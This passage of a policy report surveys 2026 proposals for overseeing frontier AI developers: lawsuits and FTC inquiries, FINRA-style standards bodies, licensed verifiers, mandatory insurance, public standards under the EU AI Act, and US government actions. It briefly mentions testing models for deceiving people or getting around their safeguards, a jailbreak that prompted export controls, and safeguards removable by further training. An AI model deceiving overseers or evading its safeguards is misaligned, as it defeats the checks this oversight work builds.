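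California has not announced a finding on either allegation. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its later public actions have focused on the Hugging Face breach. It opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

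California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the case covers deceptive safety claims. A public nuisance claim doesn't require a broken promise, so a court could find OpenAI's safeguards inadequate even if the company had fully followed its framework. The court would then need another standard of adequacy, and both sides would probably present evidence of what other developers do.

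### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Federal consumer law can also make a published promise binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims that a company made voluntarily. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, but had skipped the test, the claim could be deceptive whether or not it appeared in a safety framework.

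The FTC began looking into frontier developers in the summer of 2026. By early October, its inquiry appeared to be escalating just as companies were starting work on the White House Accord (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Later that month, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). These are steps in an investigation, and neither company has been found to have deceived anyone.

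A deception case would reward vagueness, much as SB 53 does. The FTC could test A's 99% against its records, but it would have trouble proving that B's "appropriate" was false. An unfairness claim would work better against B, because it depends on whether a practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This would be harder to prove for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

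If the FTC ruled against a developer, the remedy could matter more than the ruling. Braithwaite described earlier cases in which the FTC ordered companies that had misled consumers to adopt new policies, monitor their own compliance and keep records for the agency to review. A similar order against a developer would come closer to his design than SB 53 does, because the FTC could reject a policy that was too vague to check.

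## The case for private standard-setters under public oversight

An agency that can reject a vague framework needs staff who understand frontier models, and governments struggle to hire them. Supporters of private standard-setters want private bodies to employ those experts, mostly at the industry's expense, and a public agency to supervise these bodies. Some want a single body that writes rules for every developer, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for US stockbrokers. Others want the government to license several private verifiers, which would compete for developers' business.

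Under both designs, someone other than the individual developer would write the standard. The designs differ in what the government approves. An agency that supervises a single body can accept or reject each of its rules, while one that licenses verifiers approves the organisation and largely leaves the detailed rules to it.

### How FINRA works

With few exceptions, a US firm that buys and sells securities for the public must join FINRA, a private nonprofit formed in 2007. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Its money comes mainly from members' fees. According to TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, some of which have representatives on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is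 About to Design an AI Regulator* that board members from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, the securities industry's own rule-writing body. FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and has to approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules and hear appeals against FINRA's penalties.

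American constitutional law makes it hard to give a private standard-setter legal power without oversight by a public agency. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not make the final decision on whether a company can stay in business. An AI standards body with legal power to keep a model off the market would presumably need similar oversight.

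Critics of FINRA complain more about how it enforces its rules than about the rules themselves. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several of their criticisms. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some larger firms consider an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but gave none that label in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators and so has an interest in finding misconduct, counted at least 13 firms that deserved it.

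In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014), the law professor Andrew Tuch reviewed FINRA's disciplinary cases and found that it rarely disciplined investment bankers for advising companies on mergers and share offerings, although its rules cover that work. Some of this may be reasonable, since a large company can sue its banker more easily than a pensioner can sue a broker. But frontier developers resemble investment banks more than small brokerages because they are few, rich and hard for outsiders to examine. Tuch's finding is therefore more worrying for AI than FINRA's general record of fines.

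FINRA's record is also weak evidence of how well an AI body would do its main job. TNW, citing Politico, notes that the AI body would test models before release, whereas FINRA has little involvement in approving new investment products.

### The body that Hassabis proposed

The idea of a FINRA for AI spread quickly in 2026. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, proposed one in April. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization" whose models included FINRA, state bar associations and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. In *Read our white paper on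 a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits the organization would verify as voluntary.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the fullest public version on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would have the body work as follows:

1. It sets benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier-class", and updates them as models improve. Models below the line, such as those from most startups and universities, are exempt.
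2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily share each one up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. It revises the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. It initially develops them "in consultation with Frontier Labs", and later builds its own tests, which developers have not seen.
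5. Once the process has proved "effective and robust", a model must pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that independent experts should hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He expected industry to provide most of the money because the body would need world-class staff and a lot of computing power.

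The move to unseen tests matters because developers can tune a model to questions they know in advance. Suppose the three developers whose filters stop 90% of dangerous requests help to write a test of 1,000 such requests, then adjust their filters to stop 990 of them. The filters may still stop only 90% in real use, which a secret test would reveal.

However, it would not settle how good a filter has to be, so the developers could still influence the pass mark after they stop helping with the questions. Hassabis also does not say who would decide when the process is robust enough to make compulsory. If that decision needed the developers' agreement, the voluntary stage could last a long time.

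Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the proposal, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests mandatory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

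Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom is a former chief AI adviser at the US standards institute, would accept a FINRA-like body but divide its funding by task. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but no industry money would go toward defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would also tie companies' funding to guaranteed access, including to models that only the developer's staff use. Otherwise a developer could stay on good terms with the body by paying its fees while refusing to let it examine the model that mattered.

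### The White House plan and Meta's opposition

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was considering it. The SEC would have overseen the new body, as it oversees FINRA, but the SEC's expertise is in financial markets and it would have had to hire people who understood frontier models.

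The plan lost momentum over the summer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed it with President Trump by phone in mid-August, and TNW gives two accounts of the call from Politico's anonymous sources. A senior official said Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. Another source said Trump placed the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change course but wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment.

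Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that delaying a model's release by even a month would add "significant risk" to America's lead over China. He also believes that competition and liability already give developers reason to build safely, according to TechCentral's *Meta to the AI industry* (2026). If the threat of lawsuits is supposed to make developers careful, that is a reason to be wary of schemes that would protect them from lawsuits in return for a certificate.

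David Sacks, then a former White House AI adviser, favored an even lighter arrangement like that of the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary film rating system. A draft executive order to create the FINRA-like body failed to win enough support within the administration.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became further involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The three companies had been meeting in a working group since July. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch a standards body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by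 the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the body. Most of the details about the talks come from unnamed people. The companies had not announced a launch or a board by early December.

李 lists four planned functions for the Authority: supporting outside testing before a model's release, writing rules for reporting incidents, certifying auditors, and specifying how developers should carry out the safety commitments they had already made voluntarily. The last could be the most important, because those commitments left out the numerical thresholds a company must meet to pass. The Authority could set those thresholds, and the three founders would have a large say in them.

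The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) adds that the Authority's enforcement powers were unspecified.

The people under discussion for senior posts were not all industry insiders. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and two former White House advisers, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan. 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. But the group had not contacted everyone on the list. Well-known advisers would also be of limited use if the founders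 could overrule them.

FINRA is more than a trade association partly because brokers must belong to it to deal with the public, the SEC must approve its rules, and its board must have a public majority. If the Authority were voluntary and had no government supervisor, a developer could presumably leave after an unwelcome decision, no public agency would have to approve the rules, and the founders could choose any board they liked.

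Companies left out of the working group have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to 李, the Authority did not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, but might if their models reached its threshold. Those developers could then be judged by a standard that three rivals had written.

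Antitrust law is another difficulty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, warns that developers may break it by sharing safety information directly with each other, and suggests that a government or private governance body act as intermediary. An Authority with real independence from its founders could do this, but one they controlled would be much more exposed to Gomez's charge.

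Meta opposed the original proposal, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against an industry body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). But five days after The Information's report, Meta and the three founders signed the White House Accord, which also promises shared standards. It is unclear whether the six signatories will use the Authority, replace it or write competing standards. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules but that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write them. The Authority would meet that condition only if its experts could adopt a standard that all three founders disliked.

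### Licensing competing verifiers

When there is only one standards body, it is harder to tell whether it is slow or lenient, because there is no competitor to compare it with. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets" to avoid this problem. She developed an early version for AI with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Under the proposal, the government would set a required level of safety and license private regulators that can show they will achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways to meet the target, and would lose their licenses if they fell short.

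In Ball's version, a developer can choose to have an authorised private body certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. Certification protects the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for causing harm) when customers misuse its models. The government can authorise several bodies with different technical standards and methods of checking. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation.

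AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how legislators have taken up these ideas. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an organisation accredited by the attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut enacted a pilot that year that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

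The table compares these schemes with the single-body proposals. For the licensed verifiers, it shows the usual arrangement that AI Frontiers describes.

| Scheme | Who sets the outcome | Who writes the detailed standard | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Congress and the SEC | FINRA, with SEC approval | No choice; FINRA's staff check, and members pay compulsory fees | Permission to deal with the public |
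| Hassabis's body | The body, with federal oversight | The body, consulting developers at first | No choice; the body tests, mostly with industry money | Prestige, and later access to the US market |
| Standards Authority | The Authority | The Authority | Undecided | No legal benefit reported |
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Government | Licensed private regulators | The developer | It meets a legal duty |
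| Ball's private governance | Government, in general terms | Authorised private bodies | The developer | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse |
| California SB 813 (failed) | The state | An accredited private organisation | The developer | Protection from tort liability |
| Connecticut's pilot | The state | Approved verifiers | The developer | Help in court, without full protection |
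| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Federal government | Verifiers audit the developer's own risk management | The developer | It meets a legal duty |

Hadfield's division of labor works best when the government can measure the outcome. If it licensed private regulators for self-driving cars, it could compare crashes per million miles and drop the regulator whose clients crashed most. Catastrophes from frontier AI should be far too rare for this. Suppose a careless regulator's clients together have a 1% chance each year of causing one, and a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance. The careless regulator would have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99% for the careful one, so the government would learn almost nothing from a clean record about which of them to keep.

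The government could instead measure something more frequent, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter stops. But if it required every verifier's clients to stop 99% of them, it would be writing an important part of the detailed standard itself. This may well be a good idea, but it gives up some of the flexibility that makes private regulation attractive, and it requires the expertise that governments hoped to get from the verifiers.

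The protection from lawsuits also makes a weak standard more harmful. Without that protection, a victim of misuse can ask a court to find that a 90% filter was inadequate even though the whole industry used one, as the tugboat owners' customers did with radios. If a private body certifies the filter and the certificate blocks the claim, the court never considers whether the filter was adequate. Connecticut's version is safer in this respect because a certificate helps the developer in court but doesn't end the case.

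### Who hires the verifier

AI Frontiers objects that a developer could usually choose and pay the organisation that judges it. Suppose one verifier insists on the 99% filter, another accepts the 90% filter, and both charge the same fee. The developer saves £2 million a year by hiring the lenient one. Competition would then reward leniency, even if nobody at either organisation is dishonest. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit ratings that issuers of securities bought before the 2008 financial crisis.

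Revocable licenses could counter this if the government actually revoked them. Suppose passing a weak filter earns a verifier an extra £200,000 a year in profit, but losing its license would cost it £4 million. Leniency becomes unprofitable once the chance of losing the license exceeds 5% a year. An agency that reliably retested a random tenth of all certified filters each year would make that chance 10%. It would need far fewer experts than an agency that examined every model, but they would have to be just as good.

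The threat of losing a license also has to be believable. If only two organisations can test frontier models and one loses its license, half the industry might have no verifier until the other expands, so the agency may hesitate to punish either. Connecticut's limit of five leaves some room for replacement, provided five competent organisations want to apply.

Assigning verifiers would remove the incentive more directly. Developers could pay into a common pool, and an agency could choose a verifier for each developer and pay it from the pool. A verifier would then not lose business by failing a developer. An experiment with pollution auditors in India supports paying auditors this way. Assignment would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Ball want, because developers could no longer switch to an equally strict but faster verifier. The agency could preserve some competition by giving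 more work to verifiers whose findings it confirmed by repeating their tests.

Neither pooled fees nor assignment would improve a bad standard, so both remedies need to come with some public power over the standard itself.

### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. An insurer that underestimates a danger may have to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier that does so keeps its fee unless someone catches the mistake. Developers could still shop for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that competed by ignoring risks would expect to lose money.

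In the earlier example of the three developers, the expected harm at each company is about £11.1 million a year with the 90% filter and £1.1 million with the 99% filter. If the developer is liable for all of that harm and the insurer prices the risk accurately, the better filter cuts the premium by £10 million. The filter costs £2 million, so the developer buys it without any regulator deciding which filter counts as good practice.

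Insurance discounts work much less well for the disasters that frontier safeguards are mainly supposed to prevent. Suppose the same £10 million difference in expected harm comes from a catastrophe that would cost £100 billion, and the better filter reduces its probability by one in 10,000 each year. An insurer whose policy pays out at most £1 billion saves only £100,000 a year on average from the better filter. Even if the insurer passes on the full saving, the developer has no financial reason to spend £2 million on the filter. The policy would have to cover £20 billion before the discount matched the filter's cost.

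Insurers would also have little past data for estimating such a risk. They might instead price policies by comparing a developer's safeguards with those of its rivals, which would make common practice the standard again. An insurer has more reason than a paid verifier to question that practice, but its incentive is limited by the amount it could lose.

A legislature could make developers share the cost of an accident, which would let it require more cover than any one insurer would sell. American nuclear operators already do this. Their combined obligations and private insurance provide roughly $16 billion across nearly 100 reactors. If six frontier developers split a £20 billion obligation equally, each would owe about £3.3 billion after one catastrophe, which Google could pay more easily than a younger company.

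## The case for public bodies defining the required safeguards

A legislature that can make developers insure against a catastrophe could also decide which safeguards they must have, or tell an agency to decide. Supporters of this approach argue first that a developer's directors answer to its shareholders, while most of the harm from a weak safeguard would fall on the public. A minister answers, however loosely, to the public, who can vote the government out or challenge its decisions in court.

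A public body with the right powers can also demand information and fine a company that withholds it. It can require stronger safeguards than any company now uses. In the earlier example, an agency could require the 99% filter as soon as someone showed that it worked, even though no developer had bought it.

### How much the state would write

A public body could write nearly all of the standard or very little of it. At a minimum, it only recognises standards that others have written, as HSE does with a trade federation's code. If the three developers proposed a code that accepted 90% filters, the agency could refuse it but might then wait a long time for a better one.

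An agency could instead set outcomes and tests, and let each developer choose how to meet them. The public would then control the pass mark. For example, the agency might require every filter to stop 99% of dangerous requests in a test whose questions it keeps secret.

An agency that prescribes safeguards chooses the method too. For example, it might order developers to keep the weights of their strongest models on machines with no internet connection. This makes sense when a safeguard's effect is hard to measure. Thieves may try to steal a model's weights only once in five years, so an agency can't judge the defences by counting thefts. But an inspector can check whether a machine is online. An agency can count a filter's failures, so prescribing one type of filter would add little except the risk that it becomes obsolete.

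### The main proposals

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They called industry self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough. They argued that governments would need a process for creating and updating safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to make them comply. To enforce compliance, they considered letting a supervisor punish violations, or requiring a licence to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them.

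Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so support for public standards has not come only from the industry's critics. The standards they proposed as a starting point were risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment rules that depend on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. Like the UK government's paper of the same year, these standards describe processes but set no numerical thresholds, which would still have to come from the standard-setting process.

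Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, focused on the quality of the tests. In one of their examples, Meta tested how readily Llama 3 complied with harmful requests, but did not account for how cheaply anyone could remove the model's safeguards with some further training. They proposed an EU taskforce of vetted independent researchers that would publish standards for tests and update them perhaps once a year. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit tests run by developers, evaluators and the EU's AI Office.

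The taskforce could sit within the AI Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of the industry, or its advisory forum, which can include industry experts. Either way, the taskforce would decide how to measure a filter's performance, and someone else would have to decide how good the filter must be.

The July 2026 design by Nguyen and colleagues, which the Council on Foreign Relations published, keeps the government at a greater distance. Besides barring industry money from the work of defining "safe", it would assign the definitions, the shared testing equipment and the testing to separate organisations. The evaluators might combine RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. A small group of intelligence staff could advise them on real threats without writing the tests. Allied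 governments and public interest organisations would have reserved seats.

This is closer to independent authorship than to public authorship. It would make the tests harder for companies or politicians to manipulate, but the state would still need to act on a bad result.

Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, proposes that the government supervise. Under the approach in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), companies and civil society develop the standards together, the market rewards companies that exceed them, and continuing checks lead to penalties for those that fall short. A voluntary code is only as good as its weakest member, and nobody enforces it. Wheeler is also wary of licensing. His old agency oversees more than three million licences to use radio spectrum, and in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* he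 describes them as a blunt instrument. His approach is a relatively light form of public oversight, so it depends heavily on whether the supervisor may refuse a weak standard.

In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose a licence for every frontier model. Approved auditors would check each model against standards set by a neutral technical agency, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Industry, academics and civil society would advise the agency. The standards would cover only cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, which should make the agency's job more manageable.

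A post on the forum LessWrong, *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, describes a similar arrangement in which a model could be deployed only if it was found to meet government standards. It argues that policy should become more restrictive as models become more capable.

OpenAI now also wants mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do, as Lehane (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. However, a requirement can be mandatory even if companies wrote it.

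### What the European Commission can do under Article 56

EU law already lets a public body replace an industry code. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt common rules for providers of general-purpose models if a code of practice could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. It would do this through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation that does not need a vote in the European Parliament. A committee of member states examines the draft and can block it by qualified majority.

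These rules would bind every provider they covered, whereas a provider can decline to sign the Code and show compliance another way. They could cover testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security for the most capable models, because the Act already imposes duties on those subjects. The Commission could specify what those duties require in practice, perhaps including a pass mark for filters, but could not add new ones.

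The Commission has not needed its power to write the rules itself, because it judged the Code adequate in August 2025. Article 56 requires the AI Office to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives, so a later finding that the Code had become inadequate would plausibly make the power available again, though this reading is untested. The power may still be useful as a threat, since companies that resist a stricter code risk getting rules they did not help write. That threat depends on the Commission being able to draft those rules and willing to adopt them.

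The AI Office has stronger powers over individual companies. As Paskov and colleagues set out, it can demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, request safety measures, and have a model removed from the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model.

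### What the British and American institutes can require

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), have much less power. CAISSI was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Body | What it can require | What it does by agreement or as advice | Proposals for more power |
|---|---|---|---|
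| EU AI Office | Information and access for testing; it can also request safety measures or a model's removal, with fines for refusal | Helps companies and experts to draft codes | A taskforce on standards for tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Tests models, publishes research and advises ministers | Independent status, with company commitments made binding |
| US center (CAISSI) | Nothing | Tests models before release and works on voluntary standards | Government licences or federal testing rules |

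The British institute is part of a government department, and no statute gives it authority over developers. Its tests have found serious weaknesses in safeguards, but a developer can refuse to provide a model or ignore the findings. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Later that year the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an independent body. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to do this.

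In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the center test models before release since 2024, and other leading developers later joined them, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute sees it as an advantage that this arrangement needs no new law. But a developer that disliked the center's questions could stop cooperating at any time.

Congress has several proposals to change this. Beier and MacCarthy's proposed licence would give federal technical standards legal force. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published a six-point plan for new federal rules on safety, testing and disclosure (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*). These proposals have poor prospects for now. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026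 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Slow rules, scarce staff and limited access

Agencies can be very slow to write rules. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. At that pace, an agency that began work on a filter standard today would finish in late 2030, and the standard would have to cover models that nobody can yet describe.

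Legislators can avoid some of this delay by putting the goal in the statute and letting the agency revise the tests and numbers through a quicker procedure. They can do the same with the criteria for which models the rules cover. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that developers can stay under a threshold based on computing power, or make a model much more capable with cheap further training. It recommends using such a threshold only as an initial screen and giving the agency authority to update the criteria.

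Individual decisions can also be slow. Beier and MacCarthy would treat an audit as approved if the government did not object within a set time, as American law does with company mergers. That protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also makes understaffing dangerous. If an agency could review two audits a month and received three, one would be approved without review.

Governments will find it hard to hire enough reviewers. Paskov and colleagues warn that a public taskforce may be unable to match industry salaries, and that strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the best candidates. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in exchange for public service, stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluators from treating the work as a route to a job at a developer. These measures would take years to have much effect. In the meantime, an agency needs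 far fewer experts to set a few required outcomes and test them well than to design safeguards.

Leaving the work to private bodies would not solve the staffing problem in the long run either. The Dispatch published an argument that private governance weakens the state, because officials have less reason to stay in touch with experts or understand the technology in detail. A government that waited to set standards until it had enough expertise might never acquire that expertise.

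Evaluators' access to models is easier to fix by law. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Paskov and colleagues list what a public body should be able to obtain, including a version of the model without its safeguards, the ability to train it further, and a record of how many hours the developer spent on its own tests. The hours matter because a developer that spent only two days looking for a dangerous ability may have missed it. More access makes leaks of trade secrets more likely, so Paskov and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work in secure rooms on the developer's premises.

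### Political misuse and the American record in 2026

The James Madison Institute warns that even a well-meant regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. The US government's conduct in 2026 makes this objection hard to dismiss.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity that created a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine a model for up to 30 days before its release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The National Security Agency would administer classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order disclaimed any mandatory licence. Critics writing in Just Security pointed out that it invoked no statute, so the courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme.

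On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different law, applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the resulting ban on foreigners using Fable 5 as chaotic. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a jailbreak found by Amazon had apparently prompted the action, and that the government had followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

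Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. A company is unlikely to treat a request as optional when the government has just taken a rival's best models off the market.

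The administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, as reported in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

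Meanwhile the testing center was becoming less independent:

- In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).
- In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information).
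- By November it had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)), and its officials had received a request to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Both outlets were carrying the same Associated Press investigation.

This does not prove that the government acted against Anthropic out of malice. The Center for American Progress, which is strongly critical of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the secrecy would have done damage even if every official had acted in good faith, because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract and published no criterion outsiders could use to tell a safety decision from a punishment.

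The episode also weakens the argument against a licensing law. The choke point appeared anyway, through a power Congress designed for something else. A company can challenge such an action in theory, but Anthropic had its models back in 19 days and OpenAI complied with a request, so the courts had little chance to settle what the government may do.

### Published criteria, appeals and independent appointments

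A statute could make misuse harder by requiring the government to publish its criteria in advance. Suppose the department could suspend a model only if its filter stopped fewer than 99% of dangerous requests in the official test. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic would have to produce a failing result, and Anthropic could ask why a rival with the same result stayed on the market. The government could publish the threshold and the procedure but would have to keep the test questions secret. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar division, in which ratings are public, findings are shared confidentially with the developer, and details of dangerous abilities are classified.

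The criteria would not cover every emergency, so the government would probably need a power to act first and explain soon afterwards. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. If a suspension lapsed after 14 days unless a judge extended it, the June action against Anthropic would have ended on 26 June or come before a court. This would also resolve much of the dispute over Anthropic's draft bill, because the government could suspend a dangerous model immediately but would still have to justify doing so.

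American film censorship law offers a precedent. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and bear the burden of proof. Congress could adopt the same procedure for AI models even though it is unsettled how far free-speech law protects them.

Appointments are the hardest part to secure. Congress could give the heads of a testing agency fixed, overlapping terms and let the president remove them only for misconduct, so no president could replace them all at once. But in 2025 the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to remove members of several independent commissions while their legal challenges continued, so such protection may be weaker than the statute suggests. A duty to publish test results would help even if the president could dismiss the people who produced them. If the center reported that a model had passed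 and the department suspended it the next day, everyone could see that the suspension needed a reason other than the test results.

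## How far companies shaped the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice is the best-documented test of how far developers can shape a standard that a public body must approve. Its drafters published three versions before the final one and explained many of their changes, and campaigners obtained some of the companies' confidential lobbying papers. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last matters most here because it covers how developers test the most capable models and which safeguards they use.

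### The drafters and the companies' access to them

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 experts, rather than companies, to lead four working groups and write the Code. The AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests, according to the opening statement of the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

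Around 1,000 stakeholders from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part in drawing up the Code. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024) and drew another 354. The second followed on 19 December and drew 336, and a third came out on 11 March 2025. The final Code was published on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May.

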